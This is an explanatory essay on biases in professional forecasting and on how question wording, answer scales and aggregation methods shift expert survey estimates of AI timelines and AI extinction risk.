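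Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing the revision for one quarter with the error for another. A typing mistake in one number can't affect the other, and individuals still appeared to overreact. But this check may not remove occasion noise, because a forecaster who feels optimistic on the day of the survey may raise the numbers for all quarters together. They also still estimate a general tendency to overreact when they leave these slopes out of the calculation, so random error is less likely to be the whole explanation.

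Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found a similar pattern in inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2020. The slope of errors on revisions was 1.12 for the average forecast and −0.20 for individual forecasts. It was also negative for individuals in a separate American survey that includes many forecasters outside finance, but positive in forecasts of euro-area growth. Revisions explained only about 2% of the variation in individual errors, so knowing that a forecaster had just raised an inflation forecast would help very little in judging whether that forecast was too high.

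Forecasters also overreacted to some public information, such as the survey's previous average and past inflation, and underreacted to other public information, such as exchange rates and unemployment. Neither simple random error nor a general habit of overreacting explains this mixture well. Broer and Kohlhas suggest that forecasters overestimate the quality of their own information and underestimate that of other people's, which leads them to misread public figures that reflect what other people know.

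It is less clear whether these biases are stable enough to correct for. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, found that such relationships often could not have predicted later errors using only the information available at the time. The main exception was that interest rate forecasts were wrong in the same direction on average, which is a simpler bias than overreaction. In contrast, Chang and Levinson (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost High-Frequency Forecasts*, specified their tests in advance and still found that the US central bank staff's errors about growth were related to the staff's revisions. Together, these results suggest that individual forecasters often revise imperfectly, but a correction that worked in one period may fail in the next.

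### Career incentives

A published forecast may differ from what the forecaster believes. A bank economist who wants to halve a growth forecast may be tempted to spread the cut over several months, because a single large cut could look like an admission that the last forecast was careless. Staying close to other forecasters is also safe, since a forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else doesn't stand out. Both motives make revisions too small, and in published forecasts the effect of trying not to seem careless looks exactly like own-anchoring.

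Other incentives encourage bold forecasts. If only the most accurate forecaster of the year wins attention or a prize, a forecast near the average has little chance of winning, even if it has the smallest expected error. Forecasters in such a contest therefore have a reason to give too much weight to whatever they know that others don't.

Comparing named with anonymous forecasts gives a rough idea of how much reputation matters. For the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, Bordalo and colleagues found a slope of −0.19 in the anonymous survey and −0.18 in the named one. For top-rated corporate bonds, the slopes were −0.22 and −0.14. If overreaction is as strong in anonymous forecasts as in named ones, the wish to impress can't be its main cause. For economic growth, however, the slope was −0.15 in the anonymous survey and +0.11 in the named one. Neither figure was significant at the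 5% level, and the named survey's record starts three decades later, but forecasters may still have deliberately smoothed their named forecasts to some extent. The growth forecasts that Dovern and colleagues studied also carried the forecasters' names, which might help explain why individuals there revised too slowly.

Bordalo and colleagues looked directly for smoothing, which should be visible in forecasts for the current quarter, but individuals tended to overreact there too. Overreaction remained, and often became stronger, after the researchers adjusted for each forecaster's distance from the previous average. Pressure to stay near the group may therefore hide some overreaction.

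In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) studied professional inflation forecasts that stayed the same for a while and then changed by a lot at once, rather than gradually. They question the common assumption that such forecasts always reflect what the forecaster believes. If changing a published number creates extra work, such as having to explain the change to clients, a forecaster may wait until the old number is clearly wrong. The forecaster's own estimate could then move from 2.0% to 2.4% while the published forecast stays at 2.0%.

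### Small and frequent updates

Economists mostly forecast quantities rather than probabilities. The best records of how people revise probabilities come from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored over four years. Participants estimated the chances of events such as elections and conflicts, and could change their estimates until the outcome was known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 400,000 of these predictions on almost 500 questions.

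Atanasov and colleagues measured how often tournament forecasters updated, how far they moved each time, and how often they confirmed their existing forecast instead of changing it. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. Small steps were also a useful early sign of skill, and people who tended to change their forecasts when they returned to a question improved more over time than those who tended to confirm them.

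Frequent updates help partly because the correct probability changes as time passes, even without news. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each month, the probability that it will happen within six months starts at 26%. If it hasn't happened yet, the probability should be 14% when three months remain and 5% when one month remains. A forecaster who is still at 26% with one month left has an expected Brier score about 0.046 higher than one who has updated to 5%.

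The benefit of small steps is harder to interpret, because people who start with a good forecast have less to correct. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who moved in small steps owed their advantage to their first forecasts. Anchoring on one's own earlier forecast also produces small steps. A move from 10% to 20% in five steps of two points could be a careful response to five pieces of news or a slow response to one. Nordhaus's test can distinguish the two over many questions, because only a slow response makes the next step predictable.

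An experiment within the tournament gives better evidence of cause and effect. The researchers report in Scientific American that they randomly assigned about half of the participants to a one-hour training course in prediction. Those who took it updated more often and in smaller steps, and became more accurate. Because the assignment was random, the training probably caused both changes, but this doesn't show that the smaller steps caused the accuracy. The course may have taught people to make better judgments, which then needed less correction. Telling an expert to move by only two points at a time would not teach those skills.

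### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues used data from the same tournaments to study why some forecasters are more accurate than others. They modeled differences in accuracy as the result of information and noise, as in the coin game, and of bias, a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average.

The same game shows how lower bias, less random variation and more information contribute separately to a better forecaster's advantage in Brier score. Two heads come up 25% of the time. An ordinary forecaster knows nothing more, answers ten points too high on average, and varies randomly by 20 points in either direction. A better forecaster is only five points too high on average, varies by ten points, and gets a hint that correctly changes the chance to 15% in half of the rounds and 35% in the other half.

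| Part of the score | Ordinary forecaster | Better forecaster | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing only the 25% average | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | – |
| Bias | +0.0100 | +0.0025 | 16% |
| Noise | +0.0400 | +0.0100 | 63% |
| Information | 0 | −0.0100 | 21% |
| **Total** | **0.2375** | **0.1900** | **100%** |

Satopää and colleagues use a more complicated model, because they have to infer the three parts from many people's forecasts and the outcomes. They applied it to three methods that had improved accuracy in the tournaments: training people in probability, having them work in teams, and identifying superforecasters. According to a presentation of the results by the business school INSEAD (2023), training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Teams and superforecasters did better on all three parts.

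How much of the superforecasters' advantage comes from lower noise depends on how soon the event is. According to INSEAD, noise mattered at every horizon, while differences in bias mattered more when the outcome was further off and differences in information mattered more close to it. Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary of the research, says that training had a small effect on noise and teamwork a large one, at every horizon. It also concludes that most known ways to improve forecasts work by reducing noise. The researchers had not designed the methods to reduce noise, so their hopes are unlikely to have influenced this result.

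Noise in this model is broader than occasion noise. The misled forecaster in the coin game, who hears the result of an unrelated flip, would count as noisy even if they gave the same answer every time they were asked that day. Stable differences between people can also count, as when one forecaster always exaggerates the risk of war and another always plays it down. The results therefore show that much of the variation in ordinary forecasts was unrelated to what happened, but not how closely a superforecaster's second answer would match the first.

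A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, compared ways of combining people's forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of information scattered among the forecasters. This fits the example of the four economists, where an average removed the errors in their clues but still responded too little to the clues' combined evidence.

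The model needs known outcomes, so it can't separate a well-informed expert from a noisy one on an event in 2100.

### Estimates of sea-level rise, repeated after six years

Climate scientists have used formal elicitation for a problem more like AI forecasting, because the outcome is decades away and computer models cover it poorly. In 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published experts' estimates of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level by 2100. They repeated the exercise with a larger team in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019). In this method, experts first answer test questions with known answers, and those who do well get more weight in the combined result.

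| Study | Warming | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A different scenario | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2019 | 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2019 | 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

In the same exercise, the 2019 experts gave 81 cm for one scenario and 178 cm for the other, so the assumed warming alone can account for a difference of nearly 100 cm. Comparing only the highest figures therefore can't show that the experts became twice as worried in six years. Researchers would need estimates for the same amount of warming before attributing any change to new evidence.

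Bamber and colleagues could measure one effect of their method precisely. Ice sheets may melt faster together, for instance because the same warm period affects Greenland and Antarctica. The researchers combined the experts' existing answers with and without such connections, and found that including the connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%. That increase would take the 2013 figure from 84 cm to about 97 cm, far short of 178 cm.

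When a panel's membership changes between rounds, researchers can separate changes of opinion from changes in membership only if some experts answer both times. Suppose the panel's average estimate rises from 80 cm to 130 cm, while the average among experts who took part in both rounds rises from 80 cm to 110 cm. The returning experts raised their estimates by 30 cm on average, and the other 20 cm comes from the change in membership. If experts are weighted by their performance on test questions, researchers also have to hold the weights fixed, because a different expert may score best the second time. The 30 cm may still understate the effect of new evidence, since the returning experts could have anchored on their earlier answers.

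## How question wording moves AI timelines

AI researchers' answers to ESPAI's timing questions depend heavily on which of two forms they receive. In the fixed-probabilities form, they give the number of years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines can do something. In the fixed-years form, they usually give the chance that machines can do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each respondent keeps the same randomly assigned form throughout.

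A consistent person's forecast should not depend on how the question is phrased. Someone who thinks an AI milestone has a 50% chance of being reached within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked in how many years the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely the milestone is within 20 years.

The best-known milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In October 2023, 875 researchers gave the years by which they expected HLMI to reach fixed probabilities, and 837 gave its probability by fixed years. Grace and colleagues found that the first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years (2040), and the second group's in 34 years (2057).

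The individual answers show the same gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answer to each question. The fixed-probabilities medians were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The values in the last column of the table are linear interpolations between those points. The fixed-years question about HLMI stops at 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early survey, which later surveys repeated for consistency.

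| Years ahead | Chance of HLMI, fixed years | Chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% |

Earlier surveys found a difference in the same direction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey. It calls the two forms "logically equivalent" but reports an effect in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Its regression implies that asking about fixed probabilities shortened HLMI timelines by about 29%. In the 2022 survey, asking about fixed years also produced later dates.

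For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* reports timelines 57% shorter under fixed probabilities, but this seems to be a misreading of the regression. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years, so the coefficient of −0.57 means that timelines were 57% as long (e^−0.57 ≈ 0.57), or 43% shorter. Zhang and colleagues warn that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. It is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with three other surveys.

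This effect makes surveys harder to compare. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) used only fixed probabilities, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. In the 2016 ESPAI, which used both fixed probabilities and fixed years, the corresponding year was 2061. Müller and Bostrom's milestone was easier to reach, which probably explains part of the difference, but the form of the question could also contribute.

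### Why fixed years give later dates

Nobody has established the cause, but one possibility is that some people misread the fixed-years question. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of HLMI in the next 10 years, a further 20% chance in the 10 years after that, and a further 30% chance in the following 20. The correct answers are 10%, 30% and 60%, because each question covers the whole period from today. If they treat the periods as separate, they will answer 10%, 20% and 30%, and appear to expect HLMI much later than they do.

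Some respondents clearly made mistakes of this kind. In 2023, about 200 people gave probabilities that fell as the period got longer, which is impossible, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. They also removed some sets of answers that added up to exactly 100%, but only from people who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. People who misread the question but gave only rising probabilities stayed in the data.

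Fixed-probabilities questions may also push dates earlier because they are worded as if the event will happen. A respondent who doubts that machines will ever do every task has to write "never" in a space meant for a number. With fixed years, the same person can give low percentages.

A third possibility is that the offered years act as anchors. An unsure respondent may read 10, 20 and 50 years as the near, middle and distant future, and give a low, middling and high probability to match. If so, offering nearer years should raise the probability people give for any particular year. The offered probabilities could have a similar effect, since someone who has just answered 5 years for a 10% chance may stay too close to that answer when giving a year for 50%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-probabilities group already gave an earlier date at the 10% point, 5 years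 compared with 10.

The 2019 survey unintentionally tested whether the choice of years affects experts' answers. For narrower milestones, such as writing a history essay, the 2016 survey asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, while the 2019 survey asked about 1, 5 and 10, so ten years went from being the shortest period to the longest. The median ten-year probability rose for all 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. AI had advanced in the meantime, so we would expect some increase. But the fixed-probabilities groups knew about the same advances, and their median wait for a 50% chance became shorter for only 11 of the 18 milestones and longer for six.

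Comparing the two forms within each survey is more informative, because news can't explain a difference between random halves of the same sample. The table gives the number of years until each of four milestones has a 50% chance of being reached. The fixed-years figures again come from straight lines between the median answers.

| Milestone | 2016, fixed probabilities | 2016, fixed years (10, 20, 50) | 2019, fixed probabilities | 2019, fixed years (1, 5, 10) |
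|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 6 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Recognizing an object seen once | 8 | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| Writing a history essay | 7 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Composing a top-40 song | 10 | 20 | 5.5 | 9 |

In 2016, the fixed-years question produced later dates for 11 of the 18 milestones and earlier dates for two. In 2019, when the survey offered nearer years, the fixed-years question produced later dates for five and earlier dates for ten. The remaining milestones were tied or could not be compared. If respondents misread the question or doubted that the event would ever happen, their fixed-years dates should be later whichever years the survey offered, so neither can explain this reversal.

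The groups were small, with between 10 and 29 people for each milestone and question form, and nobody has assigned the offered years at random. Still, this is the best available evidence on the cause, and it favors anchoring on the offered years. All four surveys offered 10, 20 and either 40 or 50 years for HLMI, so their agreement on the direction of the effect may partly reflect their similar choice of years.

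### The gap between tasks and occupations

ESPAI asks another group of respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

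Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or very soon after it. But the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents this gap as a framing effect but misdefines HLMI. It uses the definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which only requires machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. ESPAI's HLMI covers every task, which is why the later dates for FAOL are puzzling. They would be unsurprising if ESPAI had used the easier milestone.

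Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If respondents understood the two milestones as the same event, the gap is a framing effect. The word "task" may make researchers think of the tests on which AI systems improve every year, while "occupation" may make them think of a person with colleagues, duties and a license.

Alternatively, respondents may see a real difference. A job could require more than its tasks, such as deciding which task to do next, and someone who reads "every task" narrowly could reasonably expect FAOL later than HLMI. This has some support in the 2023 forecasts, where the automation of surgeons and of AI researchers comes after HLMI. But solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics also comes after HLMI, and that is a single task. Different people answered these questions, but many respondents seem not to have taken "every task" literally,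 even when no occupation was involved.

The HLMI question also includes an instruction, absent from the FAOL question, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Müller and Bostrom's question had the same instruction, and ESPAI's definition of HLMI is based on theirs. Respondents estimating when FAOL will arrive can allow for a war or an economic collapse that sets science back.

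In Adamczewski's figures, the HLMI forecast reaches 50% in 2047, while the FAOL forecast is still at 20% in 2051. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect disruption to stop machines in at least 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have succeeded by 2051 (1 − 0.20/0.50). Some researchers may expect that much disruption, but the instruction probably explains only a small part of the gap.

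The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents estimate when FAOL will arrive, they estimate when four jobs will be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name a job they expect to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for that too. FAOL can't arrive until that job is automated, so by this point their answers have ruled out an early date for FAOL. People asked about HLMI don't have to think of the hardest task first.

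If the list only reminds people of difficult jobs, the later dates could be the better ones. But the list could also cause own-anchoring within a single survey. Someone who has written 40 years for one job may start from 40 for the next, and place each answer later than the last because the questions seem to be getting harder. The published results can't confirm this conjecture. Between 2022 and 2023, fixed-probabilities answers fell by 32 years for the last job and 38 for FAOL, but by only 12 for HLMI. Respondents do seem to tie FAOL to the last job, but they would do so whether they were reasoning well or anchoring.

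A survey could separate these explanations by randomizing three things: whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether it includes the instruction about disruption, and whether the list of jobs comes before or after the question. Roughly 2,500 people estimated when either HLMI or FAOL would arrive in 2023's survey, enough for about 310 answers to each of the eight resulting versions.

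### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and researchers have to turn thousands of these pairs into one date. Grace and colleagues first fit a gamma curve to each person's answers. This curve rises smoothly from 0% today toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and how far it stretches over time. They choose the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the person's three probabilities. They then average everyone's curves in each year and publish the year in which the average reaches 50%. The published date for HLMI, 2047, combines answers to both forms of the question, which separately give 2040 and 2057.

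A gamma curve can always pass through two points but not always through three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve was at 99.98% by then. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so it misrepresents anyone who thinks the event may never happen. Even so, the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

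The method of combining the curves matters more. Averaging people's dates doesn't work, because a few enormous answers dominate. The median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, since no probability can exceed 100%. Another option is to take the median probability in each year. A hypothetical example with three experts shows how the mean and the median differ.

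| Expert | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 0% | 1% | 20% |
| **Mean** | **27%** | **47%** | **70%** |
| **Median** | **20%** | **50%** | **90%** |

Expert A raises the mean in the early years and expert C lowers it in the later ones, so the mean makes the group look less certain about the date than its median member is. Adamczewski found the same pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four jobs. But the median can hide disagreement. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many researchers gave probabilities close to 0% and many others gave probabilities close to 100%, so a median near 50% would describe the views of very few.

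Adamczewski also proposes pooling the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight to give a single forecast for the automation of all human work. The next table compares this with the published method. He puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
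| FAOL | Gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, pooled | Flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 80% earlier than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though it includes all the later answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). This happens because the pooled forecast uses the median, which isn't affected by how far away the most skeptical answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence in pooling.

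Adamczewski's main reason for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is that people quote the results selectively. Among 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and none gave only the date for FAOL. Pooling would stop this, but it would also hide the most important fact about the answers, that they change by decades with the wording. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion here "undefined or unstable". He replies that the published dates already pool fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. That is true, but it seems a better argument for publishing those separately too than for more pooling.

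The method of combining experts' answers usually affects the date of a 50% chance less than the wording of the question does. Zhang and colleagues combined people's curves by taking the median of each of the curves' two parameters. For the 2016 answers about HLMI, this method gave 2058 instead of 2061. In the 2023 survey, changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69 years.

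### Whether the answers are still useful

Grace and colleagues see these effects as evidence that their own survey may be inaccurate. They argue that if small changes in wording change the answers a lot, even the average answer to any one version is a poor guide. They still recommend using the survey alongside other evidence, such as trends in AI progress, economic models and forecasting markets. AI researchers know the technology and how it has developed, and the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate.

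The researchers' knowledge is a good reason to listen to them, but averaging their answers can't remove an error they all share, as the casino guesses showed. A misleading question can cause such an error by pushing everyone who reads it in the same direction. If both forms of the question give dates that are too late, the average of the two will also be too late.

In 2023, the median researcher gave at least a 10% chance of HLMI within ten years under both forms of the question, so this conclusion is more robust to wording than any single date. It doesn't extend to occupations, however, because the median answer for the chance of FAOL within ten years was 0%.

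### How to find the more accurate form

Grace and colleagues averaged the two forms in 2016 because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. In the 2023 survey, about 250 people estimated when machines would be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that handles payments, and roughly half of them answered in each form. To help learn which form is more accurate, researchers could calculate a separate forecast for each and compare the two with what machines could do by, say, the end of 2028 and 2033.

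A fair comparison of question forms can't score only the tasks that machines have already mastered, because this would favor whichever form gives earlier dates. A period of unusually fast progress would have the same effect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. This suggests that the form with earlier dates would currently score better, but so would any wording that led people to give earlier dates. A fairer comparison would also test how well each form predicts which tasks machines master first, since making every date earlier by the same amount doesn't change the order.

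Outcomes are also hard to judge, because ESPAI counts a task as feasible when a leading laboratory could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to, and outsiders can rarely verify that. The 2019 survey instead asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public".

The years offered in a survey also affect how well its forecasts can be scored, as the poker question shows. In 2016, the median fixed-probabilities respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker within three years, and a program beat top professionals about three years later. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 70% chance within ten years, the shortest period offered. That answer was reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether these respondents expected the result in three years or nine. A survey comparing the two question forms would need to include short periods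 and randomly vary the years offered, so that the result doesn't depend on one particular set.

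## How wording and response scales move estimates of AI risk

Different wordings moved ESPAI's dates for human-level AI by decades but hardly changed its estimates of extinction risk. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions, listed in full in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, differed only in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit.

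| Version | Cause | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the last column in one place as the share of people who gave at least 10% and in another as the share who gave more than 10%. The first description must be correct, because if 51% of the loss-of-control group had answered above 10%, that group's median would also be above 10%, and it is not.

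A consistent group should give its highest answers to the general version, because the other two cover only part of the same risk. The loss-of-control version leaves out other ways AI advances could cause extinction, such as people using AI to kill everyone on purpose, and the 100-year version leaves out extinction after that period. The 100-year answers were lower than the general ones, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The loss-of-control answers were slightly higher than the general ones, not lower, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the second gap is real, naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

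AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more however the question is worded. That is a fair summary of these three versions, but they vary only the cause and the time limit. All three combine extinction with disempowerment, so they can't show whether researchers would answer differently about extinction alone. They also don't compare percentages with other answer scales.

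Near the start of the survey, all three groups estimated the probability that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extinction question came at the end. Someone who had already written 5% might have repeated it whichever version they received, so respondents anchoring on their earlier answers could make the results for the three versions more similar than they would otherwise be. Researchers could test this by leaving out the earlier question for a random half of the sample.

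### Round numbers

The median was 10% in the loss-of-control version and 5% in the general version, yet the share of people who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher. This happened because people prefer round numbers. In the general version, 47% gave at least 10%, and the median of 5% means that no more than half gave anything above 5%, so at most about 3% gave a number between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in that range, a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

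The same clustering can also keep a median from moving. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% of people who dropped out of the survey and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. This is good evidence that dropouts did not create the result. But it also means that opinion could shift noticeably between surveys without moving the median, so the share of respondents above each of several thresholds is more informative.

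Rounding exaggerates some changes in an expert's beliefs and hides others. An expert who answers only in multiples of five might report 5% when their belief is 7% and 10% when it is 8%. The same expert might report 10% both before and after their belief rises from 8% to 12%.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed the answer scale in a survey of the public. Alongside the XPT, it asked 912 college graduates for the probability, in percent, of human extinction by 2100. It then asked people from the same sample again, but had them answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them about ten examples of known probabilities. These included the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes a US president (1 in 10 million).

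| Risk by 2100 | Median in percent | Median in odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The effect is very large within each row, but some accounts of this experiment mix the two rows, for instance by comparing the 5% for all causes with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

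People who answer in whole percentages can't give a number between 0% and 1%, so someone who believes a risk is 1 in 10,000 must answer either 0%, which means it is impossible, or 1%, which is 100 times too high. If they answer in odds instead, they can write 1 in 10,000 as easily as 1 in 10 million.

Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because it would turn a tiny probability into 0% or 1%, not 5%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) includes another possible explanation. Karger, the institute's research director, suspects that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. As an example, he recalls that when a podcast host asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to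 be an optimist and then put it at about 15%. If people use small percentages to mean "unlikely", those answers are closer to verbal descriptions than to numerical estimates.

The odds may be no more accurate, because the examples could act as anchors. When the institute later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the rarest one left. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case their figure depended on which examples the institute had included. The people in the follow-up had also answered before, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers were too high.

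The experiment changed the scale, added examples and asked people a second time, all at once. To separate these effects, researchers could ask each person only once and randomly assign them to percentages or odds, with either rare or common examples. Rare examples can be given as percentages (0.0003% for death by lightning) and common ones as odds (1 in 6 for rolling a five). If rare examples lowered answers equally on both scales, the drop would be due to the examples rather than the scale.

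Even that experiment wouldn't show which answers were closer to the truth. Karger suggests testing methods on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. A method that works for lightning could still fail for AI, because there is no record of past extinctions to learn from. But if people can't accurately estimate known small risks on a particular scale, there is little reason to trust their estimates of unknown risks on that scale.

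### Whether experts would change their answers as much

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably move less than the public's, because many experts had formed considered views on AI risk before the XPT and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. Superforecasters also used very small numbers without any examples to prompt them. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and their highest answer was about 100 billion times their lowest non-zero one.

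Even a much smaller effect would matter. The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for the same risk. If asking with odds and examples reduced their answers a thousandfold, instead of more than half a millionfold, the median would be 0.003%. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect might apply to their own respondents, though they expect technical training to reduce it.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers who say 5% mean something tiny. One is that a person with 0.0001% in mind would round it to 0% or 1%. This assumes that people start with an exact number. The college graduates don't fit that assumption, because they gave a median of 5% on one scale and 1 in 15 million on the other.

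The spread of answers is better evidence. Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and AI Impacts finds it hard to believe that they also meant to report a minuscule risk. This argument is convincing for answers of 50% but less so for 10%, since Khan apparently regarded 15% as optimistic.

AI Impacts also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. If thinking about rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, we might expect these researchers to give lower ones. But people who find AI dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so this comparison can't show how more thought would change the other researchers' estimates.

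A fairly small group of people who say 5% but mean "very unlikely" could change the published median. In the five-outcome question about HLMI, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes. If more than about one in seven of them (8% of all respondents) meant a tiny probability, the median would fall below 5%. The mean is less sensitive. If 8% of all respondents changed their answer from 5% to zero, it would fall only from 9% to 8.6%.

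### When 50% means "don't know"

High answers can be misleading too. Someone with no idea whether an event will happen may write 50% because it sounds like "it could go either way". The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has asked people who gave a 50% chance of living to a certain age whether they thought both outcomes were equally likely or were just unsure, and many said they were unsure.

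When people write 50% to mean "don't know", they inflate the mean estimate for an unlikely event. If 5% of a group do this and the rest average 10%, the group's mean is 12%. The median would barely change, so it is safer here, but the mean is safer when people write 5% just to mean "unlikely". Surveys should therefore report both.

A verbal scale with a middle option has the same problem. ESPAI asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance (41-60%)". ESPAI also listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median researcher gave ten of them at least an even chance. These researchers may have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, or many may have had no opinion and picked the middle option.

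Scales without numbers are even harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of computational linguists agreed it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. One person may call a 1% risk plausible while another requires 30%, so nobody can convert that 36% into a probability of catastrophe.

A follow-up question would help with all of these problems. Researchers could take a few seconds to ask people who answer 50% whether they mean an even chance, and could ask those who answer 5% whether they would also accept 1 in 1,000.

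### How the list of outcomes matters

People tend to spread probability evenly over whatever categories they are given, as O'Hagan found with Olympic medals. ESPAI asked respondents to divide 100% among five categories for the long-run impact of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

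This share should have been larger than the 47% for the general extinction question, because "extremely bad" covers more outcomes than extinction and disempowerment do, and people answering the question had to assume that HLMI would exist. One possible reason for the lower answers is that an even split across five outcomes gives each 20%, while an even split between an event happening and not happening gives each 50%.

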